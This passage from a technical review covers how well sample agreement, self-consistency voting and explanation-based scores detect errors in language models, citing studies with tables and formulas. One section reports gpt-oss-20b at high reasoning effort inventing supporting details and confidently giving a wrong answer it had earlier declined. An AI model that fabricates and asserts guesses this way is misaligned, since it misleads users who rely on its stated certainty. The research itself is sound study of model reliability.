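More samples can't correct an error that the model favours, and they can make a vote worse. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. For an odd number of samples n, the chance that this answer gets an outright majority is

P = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. This comes to about 0.68 for five samples and 0.85 for 25. The vote becomes more reliably wrong, and the agreement score settles at 0.6.

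Explanations don't solve this if they share a misconception. Take the ice question again, and suppose the model believes that a melting ice cube adds water to the glass. It writes three explanations based on this belief, rates them 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 for plausibility, and after reading them gives the wrong answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. The ratings add up to 2.55, so the weights are 0.353, 0.333 and 0.314, and Becker and Soatto's score for the wrong answer is

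0.353 × 0.95 + 0.333 × 0.95 + 0.314 × 0.90 = 0.93

Sampling more explanations based on the same belief would barely change the score, because only an explanation with a different argument could lower it.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well existing methods catch such errors. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and used an entailment model to check whether all 16 meant the same thing. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples shared its meaning. They then tested each method on two sets of answers, one in which every error was self-consistent and one in which none was.

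For science questions from the SciQ dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors and 0.88 on its other errors. The method's averages in this table, over four models and two datasets, are also 0.46 and 0.88.

| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.56 | 0.75 |
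| Probability of "true" when the model checks its answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained network that reads hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |

A score based on variation was bound to fail in the first row, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of variation. If semantic entropy were computed from the same samples, each self-consistent error would get the highest possible confidence. No correct answer could score higher, so the AUROC could not exceed 0.5. A few of the published values are slightly above that, probably because the entropy was computed from different samples or from word probabilities.

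The other rows are more informative, because the selection did not guarantee that those methods would do worse. Even the trained network was worse at detecting self-consistent errors than other errors.

Self-consistent errors also don't seem to go away in larger models. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size on SciQ, while other errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. The exact counts depend on the sampling temperature and how many samples must agree. A temperature of 0.5 makes samples more alike than the higher settings many researchers use, and a model that gives a wrong answer 95% of the time would repeat it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time.

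### High agreement on hard questions

Agreement can also be a poor guide when it is high but not perfect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew from the GPT-4.1 family of models, taking 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table covers GPQA Diamond.

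| Model | Average agreement | Wrong, all answers | Answers with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong, among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Samples from the full GPT-4.1 agreed with each other the most, yet 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so keeping only those answers barely reduced it. The same rule cut the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini from 48% to 36%, or from 42% to 28% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Across all the models and both datasets, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive but limited, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement gives some information about correctness, but a user who trusted every answer with agreement above 0.8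 would accept many errors.

Some of the agreement between samples may have come from a bias toward certain answer positions rather than from the content of the answers. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions, with the correct answer at each letter 12 times, using the original order of the answer options and two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whatever its content.

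Accuracy fell too, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Position preferences don't easily explain this, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters both before and after the shuffle, so a bias against D should have lowered accuracy about equally in both orders. With 48 questions, chance could account for much of the fall. The instability of the chosen answers is better evidence than the fall in accuracy that agreement partly reflects position.

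Another weakness of the course data is that participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model versions or when the runs took place. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions, one prompt and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), although both models were right 48% of the time. The differences in calibration and rank correlation were in the same direction as before but too small to be significant. The finding of higher agreement without higher accuracy therefore seems reliable, but the 48% error rate is best treated as approximate.

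### Votes that lower accuracy

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, voting over many samples is less accurate than taking one. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but the most common answer among 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) used 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions to count how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer. It did so on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Yet overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This was possible because most of the losses were small. On a question that a model gets right 10% of the time, voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, but on one where the right answer narrowly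 leads at 40%, it can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

High agreement was again only weak evidence that an answer was right. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Llama's figure was slightly lower than when its samples agreed least. Its single answers were hardly better than guessing among four options, which left little for any confidence score to detect.

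Bahuguna also measured how strongly Qwen favored the letter it gave at the end of each chain of thought. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the odds were typically hundreds of millions to one over the next-best letter, so the reasoning had apparently determined the answer before the model wrote it. The stability score's advantage over counting votes shrinks when the model is nearly certain of its answer after the explanation. Becker and Soatto's separate answer prompt may leave the model less certain, but Bahuguna's result suggests that the advantage could be small in newer models.

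Why agreement fails on these questions is something Bahuguna leaves open. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested a simple candidate on Ding's data. Each question may have a favourite wrong answer that the model picks with a fixed probability, independently each time. To see how much of the agreement this would produce, they took one set of 50 samples at a time and estimated the probabilities from the other sets for the same question. They then simulated new sets, kept those with a wrong majority, and calculated

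coverage = average agreement in simulated wrong sets / average agreement in real wrong sets

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, agreement averaged about 0.79 in the simulated sets and 0.86 in the real ones, so coverage was about 0.92. Across models and prompts, coverage ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. In a separate experiment with five open models and one fixed prompt, coverage was close to 1 in all ten comparisons.

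A coverage of 1 means that the samples for a given question are independent, so drawing more of them only measures the model's bias toward particular answers more precisely. The gap on AIME may come from the different prompts that the course participants wrote, since a simulation in which the most common answer could vary between sets produced even more agreement than the real data. But Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the models, because all the GPT-4.1 samples came from the course and all the open-model samples came from the controlled experiment.

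If the model's most common answer changes with the prompt, rewording a question could expose errors that repeated sampling misses, but there is some evidence against relying on this. Bahuguna summarises a different 2026 study, by Zhang and others, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered several versions of the same financial questions. In about 60% of their errors, agreement across the versions was at least 0.8.

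### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Althoubi looked at how reasoning affects this loading. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in many ways, such as training data and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 has a setting that turns its long chain of thought on or off without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways on five datasets, with eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6.

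The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two different wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, it is

C = Σ_a n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Suppose five samples are wrong. Four give the same answer and the fifth gives a different one, so C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. C would be 0 if all five answers were different and 1 if they were all the same. The calculation leaves out correct samples, so C measures how much the wrong answers agree, not how many there are.

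| Dataset | 8B, reasoning off → on | 32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. The first three datasets contain maths problems with open answers, on which the model also produced far fewer distinct answers when it reasoned. On MATH-500, the smaller version produced 339 instead of 522. The last two datasets are multiple-choice. With three wrong options, purely random errors would match a third of the time, so some of the agreement on GPQA Diamond is due to chance, but that chance rate is the same with or without reasoning. A preference for certain option positions can't easily explain the rise either, since the model and the options didn't change.

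If reasoning had no effect, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. That figure assumes the ten comparisons are independent, but they involve only two versions of one model. Four of the ten confidence intervals also include zero, so those individual differences are uncertain.

A more serious problem is that the two modes fail on different questions. The index needs at least two wrong samples, and on MATH-500 the 8B model had that many on 117 questions without reasoning but only 25 with it. Those 25 may be questions that lead any model to the same wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where *both* modes made at least two errors. One comparison was dropped because only seven questions qualified. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 before. So the choice of questions explains little of the effect,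 although some of the matched sets are small.

### Why voting still works

On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote of eight cut errors by 25% both in four reasoning models and in four others. Accuracy rose less in the reasoning models, by an average of 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.5, because they were already right about 96% of the time.

The spread of wrong answers matters mainly when most of the samples are wrong, because a right answer given by most samples wins the vote however the rest divide. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half the samples were right. In the two Qwen3 models, reasoning cut the average share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%, though voting may do worse on those that remain.

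It is less certain that voting does worse with reasoning models. When at least one sample was right but most were wrong, the vote still picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant, partly because reasoning models leave so few such questions. Weighted votes did not beat a plain vote in any of Althoubi's 280 tests. When the wrong samples mostly agree on one answer, a small difference in confidence between samples seldom changes the winner.

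The effect of shared errors may be more visible when agreement is used as a confidence score than when it is used to choose an answer by vote. Outside MATH-500, agreement had an AUROC of 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without it in the smaller Qwen3 model, and 0.83 and 0.89 in the larger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the answers differ and the extra errors made without reasoning may be easier to spot. The difference also did not hold on every dataset. Still, it fits Del and colleagues' finding that agreement performs worse with long reasoning. Even the lower figures are well above the 0.5 expected by chance, so agreement is still useful, though shared errors limit it.

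Some of the low scores on multiple-choice tests have a more innocent cause. A lucky guess counts as a right answer, but no score based on the model's output can tell it from an unlucky one. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, with chance c of being right, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. Althoubi shows that its AUROC can then be no higher than

K/a + ½ (1 − K)c/a

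Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. With c = 0.25, this gives K = 0.18 and an AUROC ceiling of 0.735, so the model's AUROC of 0.605 for agreement is not as bad as it looks.

### Where the shared errors come from

Researchers have suggested several causes, but the evidence for each is indirect. The most obvious is that a model learns widespread misconceptions from its training data. Tan and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it. If so, models from different companies should often share mistakes, because they learn from much the same text. Ding found some support for this on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as their usual letter choices would predict. But a badly written question or a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, and Ding suspects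 a minority of the questions have such flaws.

A misconception in the training data doesn't have to lead to a self-consistent error. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, yet with GPT-4, Becker and Soatto's score worked best on it. Writing out explanations apparently lowered the model's confidence in some of the misconceptions it had learned.

Training that rewards guessing could also make errors more uniform. Suppose a model's evidence supports three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and training rewards only correct answers. Always giving the first answer earns an average reward of 0.40. Giving each answer with its own probability earns 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. The best strategy is to always give the first answer, so methods that rely on variation between samples would not detect the model's uncertainty.

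This argument is about what such a reward favours and isn't evidence of what happened in any model. The nearest evidence is Lyu and colleagues' finding that agreement became a less accurate measure of confidence after instruction tuning, and that in one model it became less accurate again after preference training. Ding thinks preference training may explain GPT-4.1's high agreement but doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

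Reinforcement learning may also narrow the range of arguments a model tries. Althoubi cites Saha and others (2026), who found that training on problems with checkable answers reduced the variety of continuations at points where the reasoning could branch. They studied only correct chains of thought, so the result doesn't show that wrong ones also become less varied. Althoubi's own experiment can't isolate the effect of training, because both modes of Qwen3 use the same weights. The extra collisions must arise as the model writes its reasoning, though earlier training may have taught it to reason that way. Measuring one model's collision index before and after each stage of its training would be a more direct test.

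### When every sample gives the same answer

The strongest reason to compare explanations would be that they still differ when the answers agree. A model that has the correct reason for an answer might repeat it in every sample, while one that produces an answer without a reason has to make up a justification and might make up a different one each time. But a misconception can also supply a common reason, as in the ice example, and the explanations will then agree as much as those for a right answer.

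*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests this most directly. It studies a medical question-answering system that generates eight answers with explanations and, if the answers differ, searches for documents and tries again. With Qwen3-8B as the model, all eight first-round answers agreed on 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

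Their method, ProbeGuard, examines unanimous answers in two ways. The first takes the concluding claim from each explanation and has an entailment model estimate e_ij, the probability that claim i entails claim j. The measure of support among the explanations is

support = average over all pairs of min(e_ij, e_ji)

Taking the smaller value means a pair gets a high score only if each claim entails the other. If the probability of entailment is 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, the pair contributes 0.3. Eight explanations make 28 pairs.

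The second way is to challenge the answer with contrary evidence. The model writes search queries for evidence that might contradict its answer, the system retrieves documents, and the model answers eight more times using them. Wrong unanimous answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. At similar rates on the 746 MedQA questions, this method would flag roughly 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong answers, along with 21 to 36 of the 646 right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers don't change.

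ProbeGuard's overall AUROC on MedQA was 0.696, compared with 0.512 for agreement in the final round. ProbeGuard's result does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because its score combines 34 features, including how the votes changed over the rounds and which documents the system retrieved.

Using the support score and the challenge together on the unanimous answers alone, the system answered about 55% of the questions with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% for all of them. For the 746 questions, this means withholding about 333 answers to avoid 63 errors, so around four in five of the withheld answers would have been right. The method also sets its cut-off from labelled questions to guarantee a limit on errors. Together, the results show that something beyond the votes can help identify unanimous errors, but not how much of that help comes from the explanations.

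Comparing only concluding claims may also weaken the test. Wang and colleagues did this because whole explanations were too long for the entailment model and shared so much medical vocabulary that they looked alike. But if eight explanations all recommend the same drug, their conclusions may entail each other even when their reasons conflict. Comparing the reasons might work better, or it might pick up harmless variation.

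Harmless variation is a concern because a flawed or unusual explanation can still come with a correct answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which used school maths problems and a fixed format for the reasoning, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid chains had no errors in format or arithmetic and failed only because they misused the relations between quantities in the problem.

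A wrong answer can also have several explanations. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) had models reconstruct how students could have reached particular wrong answers. For 52.6% of 1,848 questions, at least two distinct lines of reasoning led to the same mistake. The study was looking for variety, so it shows that different routes to one error exist, but not that a model would take them on its own.

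Other methods look for instability within a single chain of thought. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain off after three-quarters of its length and had the model write the rest again. The models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, gpt-oss-120b repeated 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

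This difference can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and let π be the share of samples that are right, r_C the chance that a right answer returns and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. If one counts only the answers that return, the right one wins in the long run when π r_C > (1 − π) r_W, or

π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With the science figures, the right answer would need just over 25% of the samples instead of 50%, but it still has to appear in some of them. Iwase and colleagues calculated the return rates only on problems with at least one right and one wrong sample, so the method's success there doesn't show how it handles unanimous errors. A wrong answer that the model gives in every sample would probably come back nearly every time.

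*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes a similar approach in which the model completes one reasoning chain from many points along it. On AIME 2024 problems, the resulting answers varied more when the original answer was wrong. They might vary even on questions where the model's full samples all agree, but testing that would require separately examining the questions where every sample gave the same wrong answer, as Tan and colleagues did.

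### Bringing in a second model

If a model's own samples don't reveal an error, another model might. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They used this by showing the first model's answer to a second model and training a small network on the second model's hidden states. They then mixed the two networks' error scores:

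error score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second

On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. It helped more when the networks were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, raising the average from 0.75 to 0.83.

The best second models were also much larger than the first. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best value of λ was 1, which means ignoring the smaller model's score. Some of the benefit therefore comes from asking a better model, and a user who can run one might prefer to use its answers instead. Someone who already uses the strongest model has no better one to use.

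Checking whether a second model gives the same answer is simpler and needs no labelled training data. The check is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes, and Ding's results are less encouraging on this point than those of Tan and colleagues. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 shared GPQA questions wrong, as it did in the main study, the Claude models repeated between a quarter and two-fifths of its errors. Shared errors are more likely on multiple-choice questions like these, which have only three wrong options.

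Of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, 13.4% were wrong. Suppose a second model agrees with 85% of the right ones. If it repeats 10% of the wrong ones, the error rate among the answers on which both models agree falls to 1.8%. If it repeats 40%, the rate falls only to 6.8%. Both rates would be lower than ProbeGuard's 9.0%, and the user would keep far more of the answers, but nobody has yet measured how often a second model repeats these errors.

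## What writing an explanation does to the answer

The explanations themselves may be one reason a model looks certain of a wrong answer. Methods that score explanations treat them as evidence, and assume that an explanation supports an answer if the model gives that answer a high probability after reading it. But writing an explanation may instead commit the model to an answer, and the high probability may mostly reflect this commitment.

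### Support or commitment

If an explanation of the ice question ends with "so the water level rises", any other answer would contradict the text, and the model gives "rises" a higher probability as the next word. The same can happen when the explanation only implies the answer. A model that gave "rises" a probability of 0.55 before the explanation might give it 0.98 afterwards, without any new information about ice.

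Narrowing isn't a fault in itself, because a sound argument should also make the model surer of its conclusion. The test is whether right answers gain more than wrong ones. *The Cost of Reasoning*, which calls the effect implicit answer conditioning, writes the gain as

Δs = s(a | x, r) − s(a | x)

where s is a confidence score based on the probability of the answer a, x is the question and r is the reasoning. If the text only commits the model, the average gain should be about the same for right and wrong answers.

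If writing an explanation raised the model's confidence in every answer equally, the ranking of the answers would not change. The ranking gets worse when the increases vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose a right answer starts at 0.80 and a wrong one at 0.60. If the right answer never appears in its explanation and the wrong answer appears four times in its own, they might end at 0.85 and 0.97, which ranks the wrong answer higher.

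For Becker and Soatto's stability score, the extreme case is easy to work out. The score is the weighted average Σ_n w_n p(a | e_n, q). If explanation e_n states the answer a_n and the model simply copies it, p(a | e_n, q) is 1 when a = a_n and 0 otherwise, so

score(a) = sum of the weights w_n of the explanations that state a

This is a vote weighted by the plausibility ratings. In the earlier example, two of the three explanations supported answer A, with weights of 0.45 and 0.40, and the score was 0.72. With copying, the score rises to 0.85, mainly because the vague argument about similar room now supports A with probability 1 instead of 0.70.

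When all the explanations state the same answer, the weights add up to 1 and the score is 1, whatever the ratings. The method then loses its main advantage over answer agreement, the ability to rank questions on which every sample agrees.

GPT-3.5 probably didn't fully copy its answers from its explanations, because Becker and Soatto got a better ranking from its answer probabilities than from a weighted vote. Other models may copy more, since Bahuguna found that Qwen2.5 7B was nearly certain of its final answer letter after a chain of thought.

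### Wrong answers that gain confidence

The most detailed evidence for commitment comes from models that read both images and text. *The Cost of Reasoning* tested four such models, with and without a chain of thought, on four sets of questions about pictures. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which compares a score's ranking with a perfect one. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one worse than random.

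The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of maths problems with diagrams and charts. The last column is for a version of the model with reasoning training.

| Score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it is confident | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
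| Answer agreement, ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with prompting and reached 80% in the reasoning model, but the probability of the answer became almost useless for finding the remaining errors. Some of this loss of usefulness could be because the errors that survive reasoning are harder to spot. But the probability of the model's eventual answer also rose at nearly the same rate whether the chain of reasoning ended in a right or wrong answer.

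Repetition may explain the inflated confidence. When a chain mentioned the predicted answer more often, the model tended to give that answer a higher probability, even among wrong answers. The length of the chains can't explain it, because longer chains went with lower confidence. The correlation with repetition could arise because the model repeats answers it was already sure of, so the study also intervened on the text. It replaced every exact mention of the predicted answer in the chain with a placeholder, kept the answer fixed, and computed its probability again. As a control, it replaced the same number of random words. The next table gives the rejection ratio for questions on which the chain mentioned the answer. There were 3,900 of these in OK-VQA, a set of picture questions that need outside knowledge.

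| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full chain of thought | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Mentions of the answer replaced | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random words replaced | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, replacing the mentions recovered about 94% of the loss, which is strong evidence that the stated answer had spoiled the ranking. On MathVista it recovered only about a fifth, perhaps because an argument can lead to a number without stating it, and because replacing numbers can break the calculation, as the damage from random replacement suggests. The percentages are approximate because the first row rates slightly different answers from the other three.

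In a smaller experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 MathVista problems, then reasoned and answered again several times with all its earlier text still in its context. After one round, the model assigned its answer a probability close to 1. The published plot shows only these probabilities, not how often the model was right in each round.

This result adds to the doubt about the stable cycle Becker and Soatto proposed, because if a model became nearly certain of any answer after one round, every answer would look stable.

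### Following the last line

Copying is easiest to see when the stated answer contradicts the argument before it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, took correct solutions to GSM8K maths problems and changed only the final statement of the answer. Qwen 2.5 3B was right 97% of the time when it read the original solutions. When it read the altered ones, it was right 28% of the time and gave the false stated answer 63% of the time.

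The model might trust its own work differently from a solution someone else supplied, so Garcia repeated the test with chains the same model had written. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time (95% confidence interval: 61% to 76%). An interval that wide implies about 150 chains, but the experiment started with 300 problems, so perhaps the calculation kept only the chains with correct steps.

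Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line clearly matters more than the steps, but Garcia understates the effect of the steps by comparing mainly the first two rows. When the answer line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 percentage points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger.

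The position of the false answer matters too. Qwen 2.5 7B followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question, with the same steps afterwards. Moving or deleting the last sentence of an explanation could therefore change a stability score considerably.

Larger Qwen 2.5 models followed the false line less often. In the same format, the rate fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Other factors matter too, since Phi-4 and Qwen3, also with about 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% and 48% of the time. These results come from one author's preprint, often with 100 problems per model, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one percentage.

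Even if models always resisted such contradictions, that would not show that the stability method is reliable. In an ordinary wrong explanation, wrong steps lead to the wrong answer it states, so there is no contradiction for a model to detect. The last row of the table is the closest match to this case, and both models in it nearly always gave a wrong answer. That version of the test did not include the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

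Garcia also found good evidence that the steps help the model reach its answer as it writes them. When Qwen 2.5 3B had to answer a GSM8K problem immediately, it was right 1.5% of the time. This rose to 2% after one step of its own reasoning, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% after the whole chain. The answer was therefore rarely fixed in advance. The model settles on an answer as it writes, and a model that later reads the finished text can take the answer from it without repeating the reasoning.

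### When the answer settles

In a long chain of thought, the answer often settles well before the text ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains from three reasoning models after every sentence and had the model answer immediately. In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest single-sentence rise in the answer's probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B usually reached this point after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

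After that point the models kept writing phrases that suggest doubt or checking, but these hardly changed the answer. The researchers also altered a fifth of the numbers in chains from gpt-oss-20b on AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when the altered numbers came before the jump, and in 95% when they came after it. The two conditions were not quite equal, because the model received only the altered first part of the chain in the former, but the whole chain, with its first part intact, in the latter.

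Scalena and colleagues kept only chains in which reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, so their experiment provides little evidence about commitment to wrong answers. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes a similar early commitment to a wrong answer, which the model then repeats in sample after sample.

These findings also complicate comparisons between explanations. Text written after the answer has settled may add variation unrelated to the answer. Before that point, gpt-oss-20b often considered the same provisional answers in different samples on MATH-500, with a typical overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Two explanations can therefore resemble each other even in the answers they consider and then abandon. Da and colleagues' truncation test would count a chain with a lot of text after the answer has settled as unfaithful, even if its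 first half had produced the answer.

A long chain of reasoning can also lead a model to assert what began as a guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. Most of the models had instructions to answer only when sure. In one example, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low reasoning effort. At high effort, it first suggested that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year.

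The results for the same model fit this example. On the SimpleQA dataset, the share of questions with a wrong answer rose by 25 percentage points from the lowest to the highest effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions that the model had previously declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the reasoning was more than eight times as long on average at high effort, so the wrong answer probably came about three times later in words. Their conclusion that it appears earlier is therefore true only as a share of the text. The model also had roughly 12 times as much text after the wrong answer in which to repeat and defend it.

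Not every model behaved this way. Two of the 14, Grok-3 mini and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined more questions. The study therefore shows that longer reasoning can lead a model to answer either more questions or fewer. It did not measure confidence directly, so the claim that longer reasoning also makes a model more certain rests on a few examples and on the positions of the wrong answers.

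### Reasoning that lowers confidence

Some results suggest the opposite. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models problems with several solutions, such as finding every timetable that satisfies a set of constraints. Each model listed its solutions and then stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this confidence with recall, the share of all valid solutions the model had found.

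With short reasoning, the average gap between confidence and recall was above 78 percentage points in every model family. Long reasoning narrowed the gap in every family. It fell to less than 10 points in OpenAI's o4-mini, but the open models remained far too confident. Qwen3-8B with long reasoning found only 10% of the valid timetables, but its gap of 77 points implies an average stated confidence of about 87%.

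The improvement came partly from finding more solutions, which narrows the gap even if the stated confidence stays the same. But confidence also fell, and fell more on harder problems. Searching for more solutions gives the model evidence that its list may be incomplete. On a question with one answer, extra text can just as easily support the first guess.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide stronger contrary evidence in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, because their questions have single answers. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six datasets, and had each model state its confidence in one of ten bands. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

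Higher accuracy doesn't explain the better confidence estimates. On TriviaQA, the ordinary and reasoning versions of GLM-4 32B were right 81% and 82% of the time, yet the reasoning version had a lower ECE (0.029 versus 0.084) and a higher AUROC (0.777 versus 0.675). Comparing Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off should be the cleanest test, but it is less trustworthy because all 16 figures in the main tables for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for another model, QwQ. One set is probably a copying error.

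To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit chains of thought from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. The distilled model then stated its answer and confidence again after reading the edited reasoning. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| Text before the stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | 0.042 | 0.782 |
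| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Phrases of doubt improved calibration but worsened ranking. Removing the alternatives harmed both. The remaining text supported only the final answer, and after reading it the model was about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning.

The paper is the best evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence, but its experiment also supports the idea of commitment. A one-sided argument inflates confidence, and reasoning that considers other answers counteracts this. The explanations in the stability method may often be one-sided, because its prompt asks for detailed reasoning towards an answer but not for objections. More text alone is unlikely to help, since calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced their models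 to continue reasoning by adding "Wait".

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the conflict seems to come from how confidence is measured. On the same MathVista questions, prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason halved the rejection ratio of the answer probability and doubled that of answer agreement. Agreement remains informative because the model commits to an answer separately in each chain of reasoning, so counting the answers across chains can still reveal differences.

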